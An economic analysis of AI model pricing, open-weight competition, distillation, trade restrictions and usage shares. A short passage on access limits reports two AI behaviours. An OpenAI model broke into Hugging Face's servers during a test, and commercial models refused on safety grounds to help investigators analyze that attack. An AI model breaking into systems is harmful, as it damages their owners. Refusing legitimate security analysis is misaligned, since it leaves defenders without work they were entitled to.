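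OpenAI and Anthropic stayed close after that. In September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5 at 51 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48. By late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had entered in second place in a ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026). On December 3, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index. Google was also releasing new models quickly. Its Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

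Scores on the Intelligence Index are comparable only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 62 on September 1 and 50 later that month, after replacing some tests with harder ones. The harder tests caused the drop, so it is not evidence that rivals were catching up.

The leading closed models also have different strengths. In one of the tests that Artificial Analysis added in September, models answer professional questions from 100 long documents and get credit only if an answer meets every criterion set by experts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 33.2% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 28.2% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.1 succeeded on 26.2%, though it had scored 5 points higher than Sol on the overall index at the start of the month. Two labs' models can therefore appeal to different buyers even if their overall scores are the same.

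For buyers without a strong preference, a closed rival can be as good a substitute as an open-weight model. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated the cost per task of running each model on its index. Fable 5 cost $2.75. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point lower and cost $1.04, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored three points lower and cost $0.94. A customer leaving Fable 5 could save almost as much by switching to GPT-5.6 Sol as to Kimi K3, and would give up less quality.

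Competition from models with published weights may last longer than competition from OpenAI's price cuts. OpenAI can raise its prices again if it runs short of chips or decides that it has won enough customers from Anthropic. A developer can't take back weights it has published, so any company with suitable computers can keep selling access to the model at close to cost.

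## Whether cheap open-weight models will keep coming

Published weights stay available, but they go out of date. In the first half of 2026 the best open-weight models were about 8 points behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index, and the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. If nobody published a better open-weight model for a year, the gap would grow to about 22 points. The old models would still hold down the price of work they could already do, but the leading labs could charge much more for anything harder. The commodity view therefore depends on companies continuing to pay to train models and then give them away.

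### Why companies give models away

Models and computing power are complements, meaning that customers use them together and a lower price for one raises demand for the other. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture at Harvard, lists big companies' desire to "commoditize their complements" as one reason for supporting open models.

Suppose one company sells all the computing power that AI tasks need, spending $1 per task to provide it, and a lab charges a fee of f dollars per task for the model. Customers would do 100 million tasks if they were free, and 10 million fewer for every dollar added to the total price per task. If the computing company charges p dollars per task, its profit in millions of dollars is (p − 1) × (100 − 10(p + f)), which is highest when p is (11 − f)/2.

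| Fee for the model | Best price for computing | Customer pays in total | Tasks | Computing company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $3.50 | $7.50 | 25 million | $62.5 million |
| $0 | $5.50 | $5.50 | 45 million | $202.5 million |

The computing company would spend up to $140 million to create a free model as good as the lab's, even though it would earn nothing from the model itself. It would gain just as much if nobody used the free model, as long as the lab had to drop its fee to compete.

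A company with only a fifth of the computing market would get roughly a fifth of the gain from funding free models, and its rivals would get the rest without paying. The biggest seller therefore has the strongest reason to fund them. Nvidia is the biggest seller of AI chips, and Tunguz says it has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models. So far the spending has not produced a leading model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

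Nvidia also has a reason to want models to run outside Google's and Amazon's data centers, where work may not need Nvidia's chips because both companies design their own. Tom's Hardware points out that companies running downloaded models on their own machines, or at a regional cloud company, don't have those chips as an alternative. Amazon has a similar reason to want cheap models, because it rents out computers. By December 2026 it had the best American open-weight model, Ergo.

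Meta's reasons for releasing open weights are harder to see. On October 12, 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a closed model, and three days later it published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's stated reason, in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), is that everyone should be free to run advanced models, even at home. Two Apple desktop computers are enough to run Muse Spark Open. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model. Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell Muse Wonder, and the free model will be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needs.

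Meta's release of the Muse Spark Open weights makes sense because Meta earns its money from advertising. It loses little if models become cheap, while OpenAI and Anthropic could lose a lot. But *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the release as a change of direction, and Meta could change direction again, so its open weights aren't something to rely on.

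DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no chips or advertising to sell, so publishing weights mainly gains them users and a reputation. They also give up little, because a company whose model is only slightly better than the best free one can't charge much more than the cost of serving it. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese company can still run its model on their own computers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

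Chinese developers of open-weight models still have little revenue. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026), a Chinese commentary arguing that heavier spending buys a shorter lead, puts Z.ai's yearly revenue at 724 million yuan, or about $100 million, and Moonshot's annualized revenue at about $300 million. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called open source more of a cultural act than a commercial one. If he needs investors, they may disagree.

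### Higher prices and stricter licenses

As a trailing developer's model improves, the developer gives up more revenue by releasing the weights, because it could charge more for a better model. Developers should therefore become less willing to release weights as they catch up, and Alibaba may be an example. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba can still use its free models to attract cloud customers.

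Prices have gone up too. In May 2024 Chinese companies fought a price war that took about two weeks to bring prices close to zero. DeepSeek charged a hundredth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, Alibaba cut prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. 心怡 explains that the big companies could recover their losses by renting out computing power, but start-ups could not, and it cost start-ups more to serve a request than the big companies charged for it. In January 2025 one of them, 01.AI, gave up training very large models. Many of the survivors then charged more:

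| When | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Raised its output price by 50% |
| February 2026 | Z.ai | Raised API prices by 67% to 100% with the launch of GLM-5 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | Doubled the price of its best model at peak hours |
| July 2026 | Moonshot | Priced Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Sonnet |
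| August 2026 | DeepSeek | Raised output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level |

The last figure comes from Mozilla, which calls it the first time an open-weight developer has raised list prices. The earlier entries, from 心怡, suggest it was not the first.

Other companies can run an open-weight model, which limits what its developer can charge. If a host can serve a batch for $2, customers need not pay the developer $5. DeepSeek publishes its models under the MIT license, which lets anyone sell access to them, so its higher prices will last only where hosts can't serve the models more cheaply. Hosts may often be unable to undercut the developer on very large models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few companies have the computers and skill to run it efficiently.

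Licenses can remove this protection for buyers. According to Lambert's lecture, companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue. If Moonshot used such an agreement to charge a host $1 a batch, the host's cost would rise from $2 to $3, and a leading lab could raise its own price by $1 without losing any more customers. Z.ai requires hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue to undergo a security review before offering GLM-5.3, which affects only the largest cloud companies. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash does not require a review. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these terms.

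These changes make open-weight models more expensive, but they also make it more likely that someone will train the next one. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a model, and the cost of keeping up grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for frontier training. After three years, the developer would need about $690 million, more than twice Moonshot's annualized revenue. A follower's costs may grow more slowly than that, and investors may cover the difference for a while. If neither happens, the developer will have to charge more or stop. Nvidia could afford that much, since its commitment comes to about $5.2 billion a year, so the supply of free models may depend more on companies that make their money from other products.

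Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, after a gap in major releases that had given reasons to think the supply of Chinese open-weight models was ending. Less than three weeks earlier, in mid-October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that people across the industry were asking what had happened to Moonshot and Z.ai, which had released no major model since the summer.

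### How distillation works

Followers can also keep their costs down by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer writes a large set of questions or tasks, sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and throws out the bad answers. It then trains its own model, the student, on the remaining pairs of questions and answers, adjusting the student's parameters to make it more likely to produce the teacher's answers.

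*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents published in AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used OpenAI's models to train a Chinese one. In 2024, they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In a 2026 project, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming work among several agents, then trained a smaller model to do the planning.

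Distillation is very cheap compared with training a frontier model. At $25 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6, five billion tokens of answers cost $125,000. Subscriptions could be even cheaper. If a $200 plan provides as much as $8,000 worth of tokens, 16 plans used to their limits would supply the same answers for $3,200. Labs can't realistically stop this by raising prices, because Anthropic would have to charge every customer 800 times as much to make those answers cost $100 million.

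A student model does not gain all of its teacher's ability, though. It learns only from the answers its developer thought to ask for, and it must already be good enough to learn from them. Qwen2.5-72B was a large, capable model before the Shanghai researchers used it, and somebody had paid for the computing power to train it. The researchers themselves warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for others to make breakthroughs. Such a developer might never take the lead, but it could still hold down the leader's prices.

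### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the work of six Chinese AI companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests. The agencies say the companies used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their staff. They also say DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring this data.

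The agencies are in a good position to know whether the campaigns took place. Their case that distillation explains most of the progress is weaker, because they infer it from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. A large model first trains on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from American models are a small part of the total. Those tokens could still matter a great deal, since a model learns much more from a good worked solution than from an ordinary web page, but their number alone doesn't show how much they matter.

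Some of the dates also don't fit the agencies' claims well. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released about seven months after R1. GPT-5 can't have helped to train the original R1, though DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of one of its models. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, at most about six weeks after Fable 5 came out, and Fable was unavailable outside the United States for roughly three of those weeks. Fable's answers could have improved the final stage of K3's training, but they are very unlikely to explain how Moonshot built a model of that size.

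China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, told Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Mao also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026), so she was not responding to the evidence. Moonshot had already denied a similar accusation in July and attributed K3's improvement to its own design.

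Chinese officials had been less dismissive in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. An American official familiar with those talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters distillation was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

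American labs benefit from the view that distillation is the main reason Chinese models are so close behind, because it strengthens their case for government protection. Chinese labs benefit if it is seen as a minor reason, because they look more original and less exposed to sanctions. The smaller role seems more plausible for general ability, since a student model must already know a lot to learn from another model's outputs. Distillation may well be the main reason for the narrow gap in particular skills, such as using software tools.

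Labs can make distillation harder. The agencies advise them to look for accounts that suddenly use their subscriptions to the limit, to share information about suspects, and to subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky because a customer whom the lab wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it. If such measures added four months to the lag, the gap on Epoch's index would widen by about 5 points.

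### What Washington and Beijing might restrict

Governments could cut off the supply more directly. In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials had found the watermarks of American models in Chinese ones, and threatened the companies responsible with sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone to Washington to warn policymakers about Chinese open models, according to 心怡. Both could charge more if those models disappeared.

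*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter published by 25 companies and organizations on July 24, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It argues that open weights increase competition, lower costs and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. It admits that nobody can recall weights after release, but argues that wider access would also help defenders find and fix security flaws. It also defends distillation as a common technique and asks for targeted measures against unlawful copying.

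If models are cheap, Nvidia sells more chips and Microsoft rents out more computers. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft led the effort. Meta and Mistral publish models, and many of the other signatories build products on them and want to pay less. *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* (The Next Web, 2026) pointed out that the three leading closed labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had not signed.

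That division ended before the weekend was over, when OpenAI and Google had both signed the letter, OpenAI within a day and Google the day after. The August list has more than 200 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have more mixed interests than Anthropic, which depends much more on selling access to closed models. Both have published open-weight models, OpenAI has arranged to resell other developers' models, and Google rents out computers. Signing also committed OpenAI to little, because the letter does not mention China and a company can support it while still asking for action against Moonshot.

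By September, the US government had considered a ban on Chinese models and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which signed the letter. It could reconsider, but a ban would probably raise prices less than the labs might hope. By Raschka's measurements in December, Amazon's Ergo was less than three months further behind the leaders than the best Chinese open-weight model. Under a ban, American customers would still have had a substitute, though an older one, and customers in other countries could have kept using the Chinese models. Limits on chips may have a larger effect over time, because they make it harder to train new models anywhere in China. The US government said in November that it would tighten them again.

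Beijing could also restrict the supply of open-weight models. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. China has commercial reasons to let its labs win users abroad, so a general halt seems unlikely. But officials could delay the release of a powerful new model if publishing it required even a simple license.

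Governments and labs also limit who may use the strongest closed models. Tunguz reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved organizations, and that OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The export order that made Fable unavailable abroad in June required Anthropic to check whether users were foreign nationals. Tunguz concludes that access to frontier models is now harder to get than low prices.

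Such limits both help and hurt the labs. A rival can't easily distill a model it can't use, so the model may keep its lead for longer, and approved customers may pay more for it. But the lab earns nothing from customers it turns away, and they have a new reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. During a test in July, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. American commercial models refused for safety reasons to help analyze the attack, according to 心怡. The investigators ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on local machines instead.

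Customers who lose one closed model can also turn to another. OpenAI ended Cursor's access to its models on November 12, after SpaceX bought the programming app. OpenAI's models had handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day.

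## What buyers pay for, and how much

Cheap models limit what a lab can charge only if its customers are willing to use them. Work that a model could already do last year now costs much less, but using the best models costs as much as ever, and often more. On some services, most tokens now come from open-weight models, while most of the money still goes to closed ones.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

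Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate it drops 13-fold in a year, to about 8% of its starting level (0.53⁴ = 0.079). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In early 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

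The cheap model in that example is a closed one. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they seem, because the frontier labs' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability. Lower prices help a lab keep its customers for routine work, but the lab earns very little per question from them.

*The Price of Progress* puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Closed models became cheaper only slightly faster than open-weight models, which hosts already sell at close to cost. A much faster decline would probably have meant that the labs were giving up margin. The paper attributes most of the decline to better algorithms, which cut costs about threefold a year, and less of it to cheaper chips and stronger competition. Labs were therefore mostly passing on lower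 costs in that period, which ended before the price cuts of 2026.

Other methods give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 listed prices for 3,208 models. Tracking each model's price from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a decline of only about 10% a year. But this method misses most of the improvement, because a lab can release a better model at the old price. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found a decline of about 52% a year.

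The adjustment depends heavily on which tests are included. Some test questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Leaving out the suspect tests hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted Zhu's yearly rate of decline by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the decline itself (0.73).

This is what something that costs $10 today would cost in a year at each of these rates:

| What the price is for | Source | Price after a year |
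|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Roodman | $0.77 |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | *The Price of Progress* | $1 to $2 |
| A token, adjusted for the model's quality | Zhu | $4.82 |
| A token from the same model | Zhu | $9.05 |

The first two rates apply to a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, and the last rate applies to a customer who never switches. Few customers do either, so most probably save less than Epoch's 13-fold figure suggests.

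### The price of the best model

A customer who always uses the best model may not save anything. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models on its tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Customers can partly control how long a model reasons. Dubach (2026) reports in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest effort setting, used 218 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, almost three times as many as the median model, and cost about $10 per task. At its lowest setting, it used about a tenth as many tokens. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose about as fast as token prices fell.

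*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* divides models by price instead. Prices of the cheapest models halved every 1.1 years, and those of mid-priced models every 1.55 years. Prices of flagships, which the paper defines as models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, had no clear trend. Time explained only about 3% of the variation in them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study has only 62 price records, and even for the cheapest models time explained just 19% of the variation. The definition of a flagship also hides price cuts, because a flagship that drops below $5 becomes a mid-priced model. The paper's main example of a falling mid-range price begins with GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. GPT-4 was a flagship by the paper's definition, so OpenAI's flagship prices fell over those two years.

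The paper also reports that reasoning models cost an average of 31.5 times as much as other models over four quarters, with the ratio ranging from 83 down to 0.5. In the quarter with the lowest ratio, DeepSeek had just released R1 at 55 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. A lab can therefore charge a lot for a new kind of ability, but customers may have a far cheaper alternative within months.

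The best models have become more expensive to use, but this doesn't show that labs have kept their margins, because a model that reasons for longer also costs the lab more to run.

### The price cuts of autumn 2026

Closed labs seldom change the price of a model already on sale. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) covers the listed prices of 421 paid models over the 90 days to November 19. Open-weight models accounted for 709 of the 732 price changes. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6% of the closed ones.

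The typical price change was 21%, and four in ten changes returned a model to an earlier price. Edgeworth predicted cycles like these when sellers with limited capacity offer identical goods. But the price of an open-weight model could also rise and then fall back because its cheapest host stopped offering the model for a few days.

OpenAI's cut of more than 80% to Luna's price was therefore unusual. Labs can also lower prices by releasing a cheaper model or giving large customers unpublished discounts.

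The $600 million that Anthropic gave up through price cuts and discounts was small next to its sales. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and Nicolas reports $33.2 billion in the first nine months, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter. If Anthropic gave up the whole $600 million in that quarter, its cuts reduced revenue by about 3.4%. Cuts made late in the quarter would have a larger effect in the fourth quarter.

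Average prices have fallen much faster than that. Ramp, which issues company cards and sells expense-management software, tracks what its business customers spend on AI. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the average price these customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in one month in the autumn. Part of such a fall comes from customers choosing cheaper models, and OpenRouter's figures indicate roughly how large that part can be.

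### Shares of tokens and shares of money

In October 2026, open-weight models supplied about 70% of the paid tokens on OpenRouter, at an average of 8.4 cents per million. Closed models supplied the other 30%, at 52 cents per million. For every 100 million tokens, customers therefore spent about $15.60 on closed models (30 × $0.52) and $5.88 on open-weight ones (70 × $0.084). Closed models accounted for almost 73% of spending, close to the 72% that Nicolas gives.

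| OpenRouter, paid use | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Open-weight price per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Closed price as a multiple of open-weight price | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Closed share of spending | 90% | 73% |
| Average price of all tokens, per million | $0.91 | $0.21 |

The average price fell from 91 cents to 21 cents. It would have fallen only to 38 cents if open-weight models had kept their January share of tokens, so the move to open-weight models accounts for the other 17 cents. Even the fall to 38 cents may partly reflect customers switching from a large closed model to a smaller one.

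Closed models lost share in a fast-growing market. Total spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). If October's shares still held in mid-November, spending on closed models grew about sixfold over that period and spending on open-weight models about 21-fold.

The multiple of 6.2 compares two very different collections of models, so it doesn't show how much extra customers pay for the same work. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens for Kimi K3, so an average of 8.4 cents must come mostly from much smaller models. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash leads the Chinese models on OpenRouter, with three trillion tokens a day.

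The premium over the best open-weight model is much lower. Compared with Kimi K3, a task in July cost 11% more on GPT-5.6 Sol and almost three times as much on Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis. The rise from 4.3 to 6.2 could also have happened without anyone valuing closed models more highly, if users of open-weight models moved to smaller models faster than users of closed models did.

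### Why the samples disagree

Open-weight models have much smaller shares in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a study of what businesses spend on AI, which puts them at 19% of use and 4% of spending. Other samples lie in between. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests to different models. Open-weight models handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). At Databricks, whose customers are mostly businesses that store and analyse data on its platform, the share was 30.9% in November, according to *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026).

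| Sample | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, October | 70% | 27% |
| Vercel, August | 56% | Not reported |
| Databricks, November | 30.9% | Not reported |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 19% | 4% |

If Menlo Ventures' figure for use means tokens, the closed models in its sample cost 5.6 times as much per token as the open-weight ones ((96/81) ÷ (4/19)), close to OpenRouter's 6.2. The two samples differ much more in how often customers choose the cheap models, which depends on who the customers are.

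People sign up to OpenRouter because they want to choose among hundreds of models. A company that has settled on Claude has little reason to use it, and can buy from Anthropic or through a cloud company. EconoTimes notes that OpenRouter's figures for paid use also exclude both subscriptions and requests that customers pay for through their own accounts with a lab. Tunguz points out that Ramp's company card data misses direct contracts and purchases through cloud companies, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. None of these samples fully counts companies that run open-weight models on their own computers.

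OpenRouter is also small. Asplund estimates that in July it was earning revenue at a rate of $140 million a year from a fee of about 5%, which implies that its customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year on models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. OpenRouter is relatively larger when measured in tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that in late 2025 OpenRouter was handling more than a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion.

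The labs' ranking also depends on which customers are sampled. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share of enterprise API spending at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's on November 30. That was only one day, but Google would have been very unlikely to lead even briefly if OpenRouter's customers resembled those in Menlo's sample.

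At Databricks, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% about four months later, so surveys of the same companies in summer and in November would have given very different answers. If Databricks' customers pay the same premium for closed models as OpenRouter's do, open-weight models account for only about 7% of their spending, despite handling 30.9% of their tokens.

Several of the companies that publish these figures have a stake in them. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if other investors believe its survey's claim that "money follows capability". Vercel, Databricks and Ramp offer routing, according to Asplund, so they gain if customers want to spread their work among several models, and OpenRouter's whole business depends on customers doing this.

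These interests don't make the numbers wrong. Ramp's data, for instance, support Menlo's main point. Four families of frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5% of Ramp customers' spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. At Databricks, Anthropic accounted for 61.5% of the tokens from closed models but 70.1% of the spending on them, so its tokens cost almost 50% more than those of other closed suppliers. But nobody has a random sample of buyers. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

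Most spending goes to closed models in all the samples that report it, but open-weight use is rising in the samples that track it over time. A lab can withstand that rise as long as total spending grows quickly.

### Spending slows down

Businesses' AI spending on Ramp is no longer growing quickly. Kharazian reports that it rose by 1.65% in October, with token spending up 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Over a year, those two token rates would add about 28% and 6%. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, so either growth slowed sharply in October or Ramp's data miss the customers whose spending was still growing. The second explanation is quite plausible because Ramp's data miss contracts and cloud sales.

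Spending is also concentrated. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median among all firms. Kharazian describes the biggest spenders as mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, so a bad year for start-up funding could hurt many of them at once. They also have the most to gain from sending easy work to cheaper models. A 30% saving would be worth more than $36,000 per employee per year to the median firm in the top 1%.

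Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Their spending has fallen since the summer, even though they use AI more. Most of the recent growth came from customer support, whose share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects support teams to prefer fast, cheap models. Support work is simple, so a better model earns little extra on it.

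### How demand responds to lower prices

Whether lower prices hurt the labs depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price halves and the elasticity is E, purchases multiply by 2^E and spending by 2^(E − 1). At an elasticity of 1, customers buy twice as much and spend the same. Above 1, they spend more, which people in the industry often call the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

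The simplest way to estimate the price elasticity of demand is to divide the growth in token use by the fall in price. By this method, OpenRouter's elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to November 16, according to EconoTimes. In the latest four weeks, token use rose 39% but spending did not rise.

The figure of 5.5 can't be a real response to price, because it would mean that halving the price makes customers use 45 times as many tokens. Use grew mostly because agents became much more capable and new customers arrived, and it would have grown a lot even at constant prices. As that growth slowed, the estimate fell towards 1.

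Tunguz's estimates have the same problem. He calculates an elasticity of 4.3 for Ramp's customers from a price fall of 43%. But he also reports that their token use grew 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold, which implies a price fall of 58% and an elasticity of 2.8. From the labs' side, he cites Anthropic's quarterly sales growth, which rose from 48% to 132% after Opus 4.5 lowered the cost of a task in November 2025. But Opus 4.5 also convinced many people that agents worked, so the lower cost may have had little to do with the faster growth.

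The economists Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service to estimate more carefully how demand responds to price. Dubach quotes their finding that short-run elasticities are "just above one", which leaves little room for a Jevons effect, in which lower prices raise total spending. He gives the example of a bank that has budgeted $2 million for AI contract review. If the supplier cuts its price tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts for the same money, but its head of operations would struggle to justify a bigger budget for a cheaper product.

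The long-run response could be larger because developers need time to design products that take advantage of tokens that cost almost nothing, such as agents that call a model hundreds of times for one task. Companies can also budget new money for AI. Menlo Ventures estimates that 55% of the added spending on AI came from new budgets rather than from existing spending on software or staff.

An elasticity near 1 means that if all the labs cut their prices together, their combined revenue hardly changes, but they have to serve many more tokens. A single lab can still gain by cutting its price, because it takes customers from the others. This is the incentive to undercut that Bertrand described, and it is stronger when customers switch models more readily.

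Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs*, which also uses data from OpenRouter, found that a new model usually gains most of its users within weeks. Some new models take those users from rivals, while others mainly bring in new use. Many applications also run several models at once. If models were a commodity, a cheaper equivalent should take almost all of its rivals' business, but this didn't happen.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open-weight models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less, but accounted for only about a fifth of use. They calculated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by choosing the cheaper model whenever it was good enough. The actual saving is probably smaller, because a model with equal test scores may do worse on a company's own work, and testing and replacing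 a model also costs money.

In December 2025, open-weight models had held a steady 22% to 25% of OpenRouter's tokens, although they were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed models. Tunguz took this as a sign that closed labs had kept their pricing power. Ten months later, open-weight models had about 70%. The price difference had existed all along, so something else must have changed. Most likely, open-weight models had become good enough to run agents. OpenRouter's customers could respond within months because they can change models easily. A large company may first need a security review, a new contract and weeks of testing, and some refuse to use Chinese models at all.

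## Whether agents tie customers to one lab

A company that only sends questions to a model can change suppliers in an afternoon. An agent should be harder to replace because it gathers tools, notes and permissions as people use it. Agents generated about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter by autumn 2026, according to Menlo Ventures, so the labs' ability to keep customers now depends largely on how hard it is to switch agents.

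### Replacing a coding agent

Suppose an insurer pays $200,000 a month for its 200 programmers to use one lab's coding agent. A rival offers an equally good model for 30% less, which would save the insurer $60,000 a month. The insurer can run the new model in its current harness, if the harness allows that, or replace the harness too.

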